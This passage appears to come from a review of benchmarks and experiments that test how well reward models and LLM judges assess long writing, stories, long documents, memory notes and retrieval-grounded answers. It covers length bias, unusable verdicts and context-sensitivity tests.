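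The planted errors are also simpler than a failure of coherence. A false date is wrong whatever the rest of the text contains, whereas the staffing plan and budget in the funding proposal are wrong only when taken together. A reward model could get all 7,200 pairs right without comparing one part of a text with another. Poor results are more informative than good ones, because a judge that misses a plainly false sentence in the middle of a text will probably also miss one that merely conflicts with an earlier page. However, the experiment covered only two reward models, both from 2024.

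### Stories: coherence or taste?

Stories should be good material for testing coherence, because a plot has to hold together from beginning to end. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng et al., 2026) introduces StoryRMB, a benchmark of 1,133 items. Each has a premise, one preferred story and three rejected ones, and the stories average about 3,000 words.

Existing reward models did badly. GPT-4o, prompted as a judge, was the best at 66.3%. The best of eight classifiers reached 49.7%, and four scored below the chance level of 25%. One of those four scored 24.0%, too close to chance for the difference to mean anything. But the lowest scored 14.9%, so far below chance that it must have been responding to some quality that the rejected stories had more of.

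Reward models may favour a machine-written style. In 509 of the benchmark's items, a person wrote the preferred story and posted it on Reddit's WritingPrompts forum, while language models wrote the other three. Existing reward models did much worse on these items than on those where every story was machine-written, and Xia and colleagues conclude that the models favour machine-written stories.

The labels make this conclusion less secure. Xia and colleagues presumed that the human story was the best of the four and asked annotators only to confirm it, dropping 91 of the original 600 items because the annotators were unsure. People may be more likely to accept a proposed answer than to choose it themselves. Some reward models may also have given the human stories lower scores for being short, since stories on that forum are often only a few hundred words long.

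Xia and colleagues sorted the items into five groups by the quality on which the preferred story had the largest lead, and that quality was coherence in 265 items. On these items, GPT-4o scored 63.4%, slightly below its overall result, and the best classifier scored 52.4%. But the preferred story is still the one that won overall, so it may also have had better prose or livelier characters, and a reward model could have chosen it for those reasons.

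Xia and colleagues trained a reward model, StoryReward, on roughly 100,000 story pairs, using the language model Qwen3-8B as the base. StoryReward scored 75.0% overall, up from 53.5% for Qwen3-8B as a prompted judge. On the coherence group, training raised the score from 55.8% to 77.5%. With a Llama model as the base, the same data produced an overall score of only 61.4%.

About 30,000 of the training pairs consisted of a human story and a version that a language model had deliberately damaged, for example by rewriting the ending so that it no longer fitted the plot. Replacing these pairs with ordinary ones lowered accuracy on the coherence group to 73.4%, while replacing either of two other kinds of pair raised it to about 82%. With only 265 items, differences of four or five points could be noise, but the results suggest that a reward model learns more about coherence from stories with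 a specific flaw than from stories that are worse in general.

Some of StoryReward's improvement may come from style. In an early version, the researchers used human continuations directly as the preferred examples, and accuracy stayed below 30%. They suspect that the model had learned to recognise superficial features of human writing. The final version still tends to choose stories whose sentence lengths vary more than those of the preferred stories. In a separate test, annotators ranked 16 machine-written stories for each of about 100 premises. StoryReward's pick usually ranked level with or above the other reward model's pick, so it is a better judge of stories, though not necessarily because it follows the plot.

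*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) is more clearly a test of taste. It has 2,480 pairs of human-written stories, each pair responding to the same prompt on Reddit's WritingPrompts forum, and uses upvotes as the label. The best off-the-shelf judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the votes 73% of the time, and reward models trained on other stories from the forum reached 78%. *UniCreative* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) later reached 80.7% and described LitBench as a source of long-form preferences. That description overstates the length of the stories, which average only 550 words, or about two pages.

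Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs to see why stories won. Winners often had a twist or a good joke, while losers often felt dry. Some losing stories were incoherent, but incoherence generally didn't distinguish them from the winners. The trained judges' accuracy fell to 72% when they wrote out a chain of reasoning before the verdict. This makes sense if the task is to predict what Reddit users enjoy, though it would be surprising if the task were to find contradictions.

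*Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing consistency. Its reward model receives character profiles, the plot so far and an outline of what should happen next, then compares two continuations. The model therefore has the information it needs to detect a character acting against their profile. It agreed with professional screenwriters on 68% of 500 pairs, but the screenwriters gave only an overall preference, so this figure combines consistency with originality and emotional effect.

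The story results also conflict with those from Long-form RewardBench. The classifier from the planted-error test scored 73.8% on that benchmark's writing items but 31.0% on StoryRMB, while GPT-4o scored 56.9% and 66.3%. Both benchmarks test whether a model can pick the best of four long pieces of writing, but because the two models rank in opposite order, the benchmarks can't both be measuring one general ability to judge such writing. One likely reason for the conflict is that the rejected responses in Long-form RewardBench came mostly from smaller, weaker models, whereas those in StoryRMB came from some of the strongest models of 2025.

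### Length as a clue

The chosen responses in Long-form RewardBench are also longer than the rejected ones. Outside mathematics, they average about 1,990 tokens, compared with about 1,460 for the rejected responses. The difference is largest for answers based on retrieved documents, where the chosen responses are 55% longer, and smallest in mathematics, where they are 5% longer. Huang and colleagues say a longer response often contains more useful information. That may well be true, but a reward model that favours length will score well whether or not it evaluates what the extra text adds.

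Reward models learn to favor longer outputs when those outputs win more often in the training data. Before Fein and colleagues balanced their dataset, the longer story won in 65% of pairs. A reward model trained on the unbalanced data strongly preferred the longer story in most cases, and its accuracy on the balanced test stopped improving at 70%.

*DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) was designed to control for length. It contains 331 sets of two, three or four research reports, written by AI systems that search the web and combine what they find. Most reports run from 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, and lengths within each set differ by no more than about 10%. LLM judges did far better than classifiers. On pairs, GPT-4.1 was right 91.9% of the time and the best classifier 68.1%. The two designs had performed equally well on Long-form RewardBench. Classifiers may have relied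 on length there and been unable to do so here, although the two benchmarks also differ in subject matter and in how the researchers made the labels.

Among the reward models that Liu and colleagues compared, scores on research reports correlated strongly with scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2, so these results don't reveal a separate skill at judging long text either. The benchmark also doesn't isolate coherence, because its grading criteria cover qualities such as breadth, depth, following instructions and readability. When the researchers examined 52 wrong verdicts by LLM judges, they attributed nearly two-thirds to the judge using different criteria from the benchmark's. In one of the other cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that a report's citations might not be real but still chose the report for being specific.

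LLM judges were much less accurate when they graded responses separately than when they compared them. In the research-report benchmark, their accuracy on pairs of reports fell by about 25 points, largely because they kept giving grades of 80 or 85 to reports of different quality. Huang and colleagues also found that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 73.6% when it chose among the responses and 40.8% when it graded them one at a time, with ties counted as errors. A developer who trains a policy on separate grades for long responses should therefore expect lower accuracy than these benchmarks' headline figures.

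### When AI judges write the labels

Chen and colleagues object that most of the labels in Long-form RewardBench come from LLM judges, so other LLM judges may score higher on the benchmark because they share the same biases. If GPT-4o and Gemini both mistake smooth transitions for a sound argument, a reward model scores higher by making the same mistake than by detecting the gap in the argument.

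GPT-4o did most of the labelling, but the scores don't show an obvious advantage for it. It came last among the 22 models in the published ranking, with 60.9%. In the four areas where it had scored the responses itself, it picked the chosen response between 46.5% and 59.6% of the time. This counts against simple favouritism, but it also casts doubt on the labels, which seem to depend a good deal on how the question is asked. GPT-4o had given the chosen response a higher score when it worked through a list of criteria, yet it often preferred a different response when asked to choose directly.

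The research-report benchmark has a similar problem, because Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3-mini supplied its initial scores. Liu and colleagues note that they tested neither model and that PhD holders and doctoral students checked the labels. But Gemini 2.5 Flash, which has the highest average, is closely related to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-4.1 helped with some of the early scoring. The gap between LLM judges and classifiers may therefore arise partly because the judges score reports similarly to the models that supplied the initial scores.

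### How well people judge long texts

Researchers use AI labels partly because human labels take so long to produce. For *DEER* (2025), another benchmark of research reports, experts took an hour and a half on average to evaluate one report. At that rate, having three annotators evaluate each of the 866 reports in DeepResearch RewardBench would take about 3,900 hours in total.

People often disagree about which long output is better. The three annotators for DeepResearch RewardBench initially agreed on 63% of the rankings, and on about 85% after discussion. The researchers who created one of the report datasets in LongJudgeBench measured 68% agreement between experts. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) describes a small test in which five experts compared each of ten pairs of AI-written research reports. Two experts agreed with each other only 58% of the time, and an LLM judge agreed with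 an individual expert 68% of the time.

Suppose that one report in each pair really is better, and that every expert identifies it with the same probability q, independently of the others. Two experts then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

which equals 0.58 when q is 0.7. Even a perfect judge would then match an individual expert only 70% of the time, so the LLM judge's 68% may be close to the highest score available. With ten pairs the estimate is very rough. The LLM judge matched the majority of the five experts on eight of them.

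Agreement figures also depend on how many outputs are ranked at once. In *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025), an LLM judge and human experts ranked three reports in exactly the same order 61% of the time. This is stronger agreement than 61% on pairs, because guessing would produce the same order one time in six for three reports and half the time for two.

Benchmark makers usually remove items that annotators disagree on. Liu and colleagues discarded items when their annotators could not reach a consensus, and Xia and colleagues dropped the human-written stories that annotators were unsure about. This makes the labels more trustworthy but removes many of the comparisons that are hardest to judge. Such comparisons may be common during training, when a reward model has to compare long responses from the same policy, which often resemble each other.

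## Benchmarks of reward models on long documents and conversations

Judging even a short reply that recommends ibuprofen may require finding a message about a blood thinner that the user sent much earlier. The evidence could also be in a contract, search results or months of chat. Huang and colleagues planted errors in long responses, whereas the benchmarks below test whether reward models can judge responses, which may be short, against a long context.

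### Long-RewardBench

In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) introduced a benchmark of 1,900 items with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. They took questions, documents and reference answers from existing tests of language models. The tasks include answering questions about documents, summarising, citing sources and debugging code. Several language models answered each question, and an automatic metric scored their answers against the reference. For summaries, the metric was ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording two texts share in the same order. The higher-scoring answer became the preferred one.

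The researchers often damaged the input to get answers of clearly different quality. In half of the 1,000 pairs, the same model wrote both answers, but it may have written one from a document with thousands of tokens cut out or thousands of distracting tokens added. The preferred answer typically scored 40 to 80% higher than the other. The remaining 900 items require ranking two, three or four answers.

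This method produces labels without anyone reading 128,000 tokens, but the metrics are crude. ROUGE-L gives a low score to a good summary that uses different words from the reference, so a judge that disagrees with the label may sometimes be right.

In a first test, four LLM judges compared pairs of answers to questions about a single document and to synthetic reasoning problems. With contexts under 1,000 tokens, most did well, and one was almost always right on the single-document questions. At 4,000 tokens, all four fell below 50%, and none recovered consistently at greater lengths. At 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0% on the reasoning problems.

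The drop at 4,000 tokens is specific to those two kinds of question. Across all the tasks, Llama 3.3 70B chose correctly in 74.9% of pairs at 4,000 tokens and 36.5% at 128,000, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 57.9% to 80.9%. The mix of tasks also changes with length. About 60% of the 4,000-token items are summaries or safety tests. At 128,000 tokens there are no safety tests, and 45% of the items are questions about a single document. The changes in accuracy between lengths may therefore be partly due to the different tasks.

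### Why a score below 50% is not random guessing

Tang and colleagues describe the scores below 50% as near-random. But a judge that tossed a coin would get about half the pairs right, so guessing can't explain a score of 0%. A judge can lose a point by preferring the wrong answer, or by producing no usable verdict at all. If u is the share of pairs with a usable verdict and a is the accuracy on those pairs, then

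score = u × a

Llama's 36.5% at 128,000 tokens is compatible with very different judges:

- It always gave a verdict and was right 36.5% of the time.
- It gave a verdict on 73% of the pairs and guessed.
- It gave a verdict on 45% of the pairs and was right 81% of the time.

A developer should avoid the first judge. The third might be useful with a simpler answer format or a second attempt. The published scores don't distinguish between these cases.

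The judges' outputs do show that unusable verdicts were common. Tang and colleagues identify two failure patterns. In one, the judge ignores the required format or gives a verdict with no basis in the context. In the other, the explanation contradicts the verdict, as when a judge points out an invented date in answer A and then chooses A. (The second kind of output is readable, so it can still earn a point by luck.)

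Some scores are hard to explain any other way. Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B chose correctly in 49 to 60% of pairs, depending on the task, but scored 0% when it had to rank two answers, which is the same decision in a different format. Con-J-Qwen2-7B, which has an input limit of 32,000 tokens, scored 0.8% on pairs at 128,000 tokens.

A classifier always outputs a number, so it avoids the format problem. Without any long-context training, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B averaged 50.1% on the whole benchmark, well above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 40.9%. But on the 300 items that required ranking two answers, it got the order right only 41.0% of the time, which is too far below the 50% expected from guessing to be chance. Either the classifier systematically scored the worse answers higher or some of the labels are wrong.

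The averages also have to be judged against a lower chance level than the pairs. Random guessing gets a pair right half the time, but it ranks three answers correctly only one time in six and four answers one time in 24. Chance level for the whole benchmark is therefore 37.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores just 3.4 points above it.

Even that figure is uncertain, because the paper's appendix describes a more generous scoring rule that gives partial credit for each answer in its correct position. Guessing would score about 43.4% overall under that rule. If the published averages use this rule, Gemini did worse than chance, and the best LLM judge the researchers trained, at 43.9%, was barely above chance.

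### Training a judge on long contexts

Tang and colleagues first tried two standard ways of extending a judge's input limit. Both improved its long-context scores somewhat but clearly lowered its scores on short contexts. A better approach needs training examples with reliable verdicts, which are hard to get because strong judges also make mistakes at 128,000 tokens. Their LongRM recipe avoids this problem by judging first and adding the length afterwards:

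1. Find the passages that matter for the question and set the rest of the document aside.
2. Have a strong model judge the answers from those passages alone and explain its verdict.
3. Put the other text back until the context reaches the target length, and keep the verdict and explanation as the training target.

The judge in training thus learns to give, from the full document, the verdict that a stronger model reached from a short extract.

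A second stage deals with explanations that contradict verdicts. Several existing reward models score each answer separately and explain their scores. The researchers treat the score with the most agreement as correct and train the judge to prefer its explanation over those given for outlying scores. The two stages together take at most 36 hours on eight A100 GPUs.

The table gives scores before and after training, in per cent. The last column is the original RewardBench, which has short contexts.

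| Judge | Pairs at 4,000 tokens | Pairs at 128,000 tokens | Whole long benchmark | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.9 | 80.9 | 40.9 | 88.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.9 | 25.2 | 31.3 | 81.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 60.3 | 87.0 | 43.9 | 78.1 |
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B | 65.4 | 0.8 | 27.5 | 84.4 |
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B, trained | 65.4 | 73.9 | 43.7 | 84.3 |

Some of this gain must come from better judgment, because a judge that had learned only to use the right format would score about 50% at 128,000 tokens, and the trained Qwen3-8B scored 87.0%. At 8,000 tokens, however, training raised the same model's score only from 48.2% to 51.8%. Two classifiers, which had no format problem to fix, gained only two to three points overall from a version of the same training.

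The researchers also used LongRM to train language models. For each of 4,000 long prompts, a model wrote two answers, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the one that LongRM scored higher. On a separate long-context benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 35.0 to 35.9, and Qwen3-8B from 37.8 to 38.0. Selecting answers with the original, short-context judges slightly lowered both scores. Both results favour LongRM, but the gains are small compared with the improvement in judging accuracy.

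### Judging what a model remembers

Many AI systems reply to a long conversation from a *memory*, a set of notes they update as it goes on, instead of rereading the conversation each time. The advice to the user with the sore knee then depends on whether the notes mention the blood thinner.

*MemoryRewardBench* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests whether LLM judges can tell good memory notes from bad ones. Each of the 2,400 items contains the original material (8,000 to 128,000 tokens), two records of how a memory developed, and the final output each led to. The tasks are reasoning over long documents, answering questions about conversations that may run to hundreds of turns, and writing long texts that follow a set of instructions.

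Some labels are outcome-based, meaning one memory led to a correct answer and the other to a wrong one. Others are process-based, meaning both memories led to a correct answer but one was more accurate or concise. The researchers created the worse memory by removing key evidence from the source, adding mistaken or repeated notes, skipping some updates, or changing the writing instructions.

They tested 13 models. Guessing would score 50%, and unreadable verdicts again counted as wrong. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 came first at 74.75%, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro at 71.6%. Claude scored 87.1% on long-form writing, 68.9% on long documents and 68.25% on conversations. Conversations were the hardest task for most of the other models too, and several fell below 50%.

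These averages combine near-perfect results with results no better than chance. Claude chose correctly more than 90% of the time when the worse record lacked key evidence, but scored 47.8% and 52.7% in two groups where the worse record had extra clutter. It also scored 45.9% on process-based pairs from Mem0, one of the two memory systems in the conversation task. These three groups contain a quarter of the items but account for half of Claude's errors. Claude was right on about 83% of the remaining items.

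The labels may partly explain why all 13 models scored below 50% on the process-based Mem0 pairs. In one published example, the question is what James is interested in. The preferred memory is a four-word note that James enjoys reading books, and the rejected one is a dated quotation in which James explains why. A judge that values detail would choose the quotation, which might be the better choice for an assistant that has to remember someone for months. But Claude scored 84.3% on the process-based pairs from the other memory system, A-Mem, so the type of label alone doesn't explain the low scores.

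Judges also tended to favour whichever of the two records came first when both led to correct answers, but their preferences were much more stable when only one did. This may mean that judges rely heavily on the final answer and give less weight to the notes behind it. That would be a problem for a developer who wants to reward good notes before anyone has asked the question that depends on them.

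GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model, scored 75.9% when A-Mem's notes had tags such as "personal-communication" and 62.0% when they did not. Part of the difficulty therefore seems to be finding the relevant notes. The judge in the conversation task compares memories rather than replies, so even a perfect score would not show that it can pick the better reply. A judge could recognise that the blood thinner belongs in the notes and still prefer the reply that recommends ibuprofen. The synthetic pairs in MUSIC, the work on multi-turn data by Li and colleagues, come closer to testing this because they contrast whole conversations.

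### Answers that have to match a document

Many assistants look up documents and write an answer from them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The answer should contain only what the documents support, and the assistant should decline to answer if the documents don't cover the question.

Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Context Matter?*, built ContextualJudgeBench, a set of 2,000 response pairs, around an ordered list of criteria. The judge should first check whether it was right to answer or refuse. If both responses answer, the judge should prefer the more faithful one, which sticks more closely to the document. If they are equally faithful, it should prefer the more complete one, and if they are also equally complete, the more concise one. Without this order, it would be unclear how to rank a response that is more relevant but less faithful than the other.

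The best judge, OpenAI's o1, scored 55.3%. Each LLM judge saw every pair in both orders and had to choose correctly both times, so guessing would score 25%. A classifier scores each response separately, so guessing would score 50%. The best general-purpose classifier tested in *RAGferee* (Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues, 2025) scored 59.7%. It did not necessarily judge better than o1, whose accuracy in a single order could be from 55.3% to about 78%, depending on how many of its errors came from changing its choice when the order was reversed.

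Classifiers did worst on refusals. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 correctly scored the answer above the refusal 92.8% of the time when the document contained the answer, but correctly scored the refusal higher only 8.0% of the time when it didn't. It strongly favored answering, whatever the document contained. Classifiers don't produce unusable outputs, so those can't explain this result.

The same Skywork classifier did much better in an older benchmark, *RAG-RewardBench* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), where it was right 70.5% of the time on questions that the retrieved documents could not answer. That benchmark tested 45 reward models on 1,485 pairs, and the best scored 78.3% overall. Xu and colleagues asked a language model to write refusals and invented answers, while Jin and colleagues collected responses from 24 models and had four commercial models grade them. The classifier's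 8.0% may therefore depend on how Xu and colleagues' refusals were worded, as well as on a general tendency to score refusals low.

Coman and colleagues showed that a small amount of suitable training data can correct much of this. They trained classifiers on 4,000 pairs of answers to questions with retrieved documents, about a tenth of which called for a refusal. Overall accuracy on ContextualJudgeBench rose to between 70 and 75%, and accuracy on unanswerable questions to between 66 and 83%. The general-purpose classifiers had trained on 80,000 to 2.4 million pairs. When the researchers left the documents out of the training examples, accuracy was only 52 to 57%, so the improvement depended on seeing the answers together with the documents. (A more direct way to check whether a reward model uses its context is to delete or swap it and see whether the score changes.)

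### Is the gap closing?

Newer models are probably better at finding facts in long contexts. In MemoryRewardBench, they often beat much larger, older ones. Qwen3-4B scored 52.4%, slightly more than the 51.8% scored by Qwen2.5-72B, a model 18 times its size. Size still helped within a generation, and the largest open-weight Qwen3 model tested scored 66.6%. Some of the improvement may come from following the answer format more reliably, since the older Qwen2.5-7B scored 38.2%, well below chance.

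Length also affected the strongest models less. Llama 3.3 70B, from 2024, fell from 65.4% at 8,000 tokens to 35.8% at 128,000. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70.9% and 68.8% at the same lengths, and higher at lengths in between. Its errors depended more on the kind of comparison than on the amount of text. Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models than those tested.

A test from September 2026 seems to suggest the opposite. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, ran 14 open-weight models, including some from the recent Qwen3.5 family, on part of ContextualJudgeBench and found them barely better than chance. However, they calculated the probability each model assigned to each response, word by word, and counted the more probable response as the model's choice, instead of asking the model for a verdict. This method favours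 short responses, because longer ones have lower total probabilities. They also left out items above 4,096 tokens. A model that does badly on this test could still judge well when prompted to compare two responses.

The researchers also built 1,220 response pairs from questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria and had LLM judges label them. Ministral-8B scored 59.3% on the test pairs before training and 61.9% after training on the unmodified legal pairs. When the researchers rewrote responses so that the preferred and rejected ones were closer in length, the same training raised the score to 81.8%. Adding general document-based pairs raised it to 84.9%. Length differences in the training data therefore caused much of the model's apparent inability to judge legal answers.

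The training also helped with questions about American housing law. Before training, Ministral-8B almost always chose "Yes", so it was right on every question where the answer was yes and on 0.3% of those where it was no. After training, it was right on 60.7% of the "yes" questions and 74.2% of the "no" questions. Accuracy on American bar exam questions, which involve more complicated legal scenarios, rose by only about four points.

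Better judges can also change the conclusions of earlier evaluations. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a small pilot study, compared how Claude Haiku and a Llama model answer questions that a document covers only in part. With Haiku as the judge, the two models differed narrowly. Claude Sonnet 5.5 found many more unsupported claims in the same answers, and the difference disappeared. The rate of added claims rose from 0.25 to 0.56 for Haiku's answers and from 0.26 to 0.41 for the Llama model's. Because the rate rose for both models, most of the gap between the judges probably comes from Haiku being too lenient in general. The larger rise for Haiku's answers might mean that it also favoured its own writing, but differences in how the two models write could also explain it, and the pilot could not separate the two explanations.

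## Experiments that change the context and watch the score

A reward model may pick paracetamol for the user with the sore knee for reasons unrelated to the blood thinner. The paracetamol reply may be better written, or the reward model may score paracetamol higher for everyone. A benchmark item can't separate these explanations, but an experimenter can do so by deleting the message about the blood thinner and scoring the same two replies again. If the reward model was using the message, the ibuprofen reply should now do better against the paracetamol reply than it did before.

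The experiment measures how the gap between the two scores changes when the message is removed. Suppose ibuprofen scores 1.0 and paracetamol 2.0 with the message, and they score 3.0 and 2.5 without it. The gap moves from 1.0 in favour of paracetamol to 0.5 in favour of ibuprofen, which is the right direction because removing the message weakens the case for paracetamol. Paracetamol's own score still rises, but this isn't necessarily a fault, because training leaves the overall score level for each prompt arbitrary. Comparing the gaps cancels any shift that affects all replies to a prompt equally, and any general advantage that one reply has over the other.

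In practice, the overall level of the scores carries some information. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) used six reward models to select the top 30% of about 1,500 responses to 378 prompts. The selected responses had an average human rating of 3.20 to 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. Subtracting each prompt's typical score, which leaves the ranking within every prompt unchanged, lowered the average rating of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Still, a change in ranking is stronger evidence than a change in score.

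### Deleting or swapping the question

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) edited the inputs of reward models that score solutions to mathematics problems. They deleted the question, swapped it for a different one, replaced its numbers with random ones, or cut part or all of the working. They measured how much each edit changed the scores of 32 solutions per problem. Deleting the question generally changed the scores least. Swapping it changed them more, and replacing the numbers changed them most, especially for simple word problems. Of the cuts to the working, leaving only the final answer had the largest effect.

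They also used the edited inputs for best-of-N selection. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over four test sets, for two pairings of a language model with a reward model.

| What the reward model received | Qwen model, best of 16 | Llama model, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No reward model used | 64.4 | 24.8 |
| Question and full solution | 66.5 | 35.2 |
| Question deleted | 66.1 | 32.2 |
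| First half of solution cut | 65.5 | 32.2 |
| Second half of solution cut | 64.6 | 32.6 |
| Question swapped | 65.4 | 24.0 |

The drop from 66.5 to 66.1 is small, but the reward model had added only 2.1 points. The Llama test leaves more room for a difference because the reward model added 10.4 points. Deleting the question removed 3.0 of them, more than a quarter.

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly check whether a solution is consistent with itself, and that understanding the problem matters less than people assume. The swapped questions count against a strong version of this. With the Llama reward model, a wrong question wiped out the whole benefit of selection. If the model had ignored the question, a wrong one would have done no more harm than a missing one. The loss is reasonable, since none of the eight solutions answered the new question. A large change in score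 after the numbers change is also desirable, because the old solution no longer fits the problem.

A simpler explanation for the small effect of deletion is that a worked solution often reveals its question. A solution that defines x as the number of apples and writes 3x + 5 = 20 contains most of what a reader needs to check the algebra, whereas a two-sentence reply that recommends ibuprofen reveals almost nothing about who asked. All 16 candidates were also attempts at the same problem, so they differed mainly in their mistakes, many of which are visible in the working.

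The experiment covers only mathematics and two families of reward models, both from 2024. These models learned from right-or-wrong labels, instead of preferences, to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. A harder test would include a good answer to a similar question among the candidates.

### Similar prompts with swapped responses

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) had already built such a test, Contrast Instructions, in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*. They searched four existing datasets for pairs of prompts that are similar in wording but need different responses. In one pair, the prompts ask for the three primary colours in subtractive and in additive colour models. The answer is cyan, magenta and yellow for the subtractive model, and red, green and blue for the additive one. Both answers are true and equally fluent, so a reward model can only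 pick the right one by using the prompt.

The researchers measured two things:

- *Response consistency* is how often, for a given prompt, the reward model scores that prompt's own response above the other prompt's.
- *Instruction consistency* is how often, for a given response, the reward model gives a higher score when the response follows its own prompt than when it follows the other one.

Reward models based on LLaMA-7B, a small language model from early 2023, averaged 53.6% on response consistency and 49.4% on instruction consistency, where guessing would score 50% on both. Three of the researchers judged 100 items, and their majority verdicts scored 82.8% and 81.7%.

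A low instruction score is weaker evidence of failure than a low response score. The instruction score compares rewards across prompts, so a reward model that picked the right response every time could still get an instruction score near 50% if one prompt in each pair happened to raise all rewards. The response score avoids this problem because it compares responses to the same prompt. On questions from the Stack Exchange forums it was 50.1%, so the reward model did about as well as chance at picking which of two answers belonged to the question.

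The same reward models averaged 75.6% on ordinary test pairs, where one response is often better in ways a reader can see without studying the prompt, such as clarity or detail. Training the models on examples in the Contrast Instructions format raised response consistency to 64.2% and instruction consistency to 62.9%, but raised ordinary accuracy by just one point. A developer who tracked only ordinary accuracy would hardly have noticed the improvement or the original problem.

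Shen and colleagues then trained one policy with a standard reward model and another with the more consistent one. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10, the second policy scored 3.89 on single-turn questions and 3.18 on multi-turn ones, versus 3.44 and 2.39 for the first. Human raters gave the second policy a usefulness score of 57.8%, versus 50.9% for the first, with almost no difference in relevance or factual accuracy. The standard policy's answers also tended to become less useful as they went on. This is one comparison between two weak policies, but it suggests that the fault in the reward model affected what the policy learned.

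### The same pair with the opposite right answer

In Contrast Instructions, each response belongs to a different question. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) instead kept the request the same and changed only the context. One request is for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response covers nutrition and the history of the topping, and the other covers its effect on restaurant sales. The first is better for a student writing for a nutrition class, and the second is better for a student entering a business competition.

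GPT-4 Turbo wrote more than 20,000 such examples in pairs, with the preference reversed between the two contexts in each pair. A reward model that ignores the context will therefore get exactly one example in each pair right and score 50%, even if it judges general quality well. One version of the data states the context as a criterion, such as "uses verified nutritional facts". The other describes a scenario from which the reader has to infer what matters. The table shows accuracy in per cent. It includes results on Multifaceted Bench, another team's dataset, whose pairs are also ambiguous without context.

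| Judge | No context | Criterion | Scenario | Multifaceted Bench, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM (13B classifier) | 52.3 | 87.6 | 77.3 | 65.5 |
| Mistral RM (7B classifier) | 51.0 | 86.7 | 74.9 | 67.9 |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B judge) | 51.6 | 92.5 | 81.1 | 68.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (judge) | 50.2 | 90.1 | 74.8 | 64.0 |
| Mistral RM, fine-tuned | 51.1 | 98.5 | 96.2 | 78.7 |
| People (100 examples) | – | 97.0 | 95.0 | – |

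These reward models used context even before any special training. They did worse when they had to infer the criterion from a scenario than when it was stated, although people found the scenarios almost as easy. Fine-tuning on the new data closed the gap, but the gain was about 21 points on scenarios from the same generator and 11 on Multifaceted Bench, so some of what the model learned was probably specific to GPT-4 Turbo's way of writing these examples. Pitis and colleagues also say they made the preferences rather easy to judge once the context is known, to avoid ambiguous labels.

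The drop from criteria to scenarios fits their analysis of where errors come from. Let Δ be the true difference in value between two replies and Δ̂ the reward model's estimate of it. Let c be the user's actual context and ĉ the context that the reward model assumes. Then

|Δ_c − Δ̂_ĉ| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|

The first term on the right is the error that would remain if the reward model knew the context. The second is the error from assuming the wrong one. Suppose that, for a user on a blood thinner, paracetamol is better than ibuprofen by 2.0. A reward model that knows about the drug puts the difference at 1.5, but one that assumes a healthy user puts it at −0.5. The total error is 2.5, of which 0.5 comes from judging and 2.0 from the wrong assumption. More training on painkiller comparisons would mostly address the smaller part. (Stating the context also avoids having to pool hidden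 contexts, which Bradley-Terry training does by Borda count.)

Two further experiments suggest that inferring the context is often harder than judging responses once the context is known. In the first, GPT-4 guessed a context for each of 1,000 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous chatbots. Adding these guesses raised the fine-tuned model's agreement with the votes from 77.2% to only 78.1%. In the second, GPT-4 saw each vote before writing the context, and agreement reached 90.9%. That figure overstates the benefit of context, because a context written with knowledge of the winner can give the answer away.

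The other experiment provided more evidence for inferring the context. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the test data as five invented users would, each with a written profile. The fine-tuned reward model agreed with the labels 52.8% of the time on average with no profile, and 80.3% with the true profile. GPT-4 Turbo then reconstructed each profile from examples of that user's choices. Agreement was 63.7% with profiles reconstructed from two examples, and 76.2% with profiles reconstructed from 32. Without a profile, the reward model agreed with two of the five users well below 50% of the time, so it would have pushed a policy away from what they wanted.

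### When stated criteria conflict with the default

Models that use context when it agrees with a sensible judgment may still fail to follow unusual instructions. Pitis and colleagues tested this by instructing models to give higher ratings to poor responses. On one dataset, Llama 3 Instruct (8B) picked the normally better response 88.3% of the time with no added context and 86.5% of the time with the instruction, so the instruction made almost no difference. GPT-4 Turbo fell from 85.4% to 30.9%, and the fine-tuned reward model from 91.3% to 29.3%. A reward model that prefers bad answers has no practical use, but the test shows that a model's default preference can persist despite a plain instruction to reverse it.

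*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports a more realistic version. Its benchmark has 3,725 pairs of responses, including text, images, video and audio, and annotators wrote the criterion for each comparison. The researchers first asked each model for its preference without the criterion, then grouped the pairs by whether that preference matched the correct answer. When given the criterion, GPT-4o-mini was on average 26.3% less accurate on the conflicting pairs than on the matching ones, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 18.5% less accurate.

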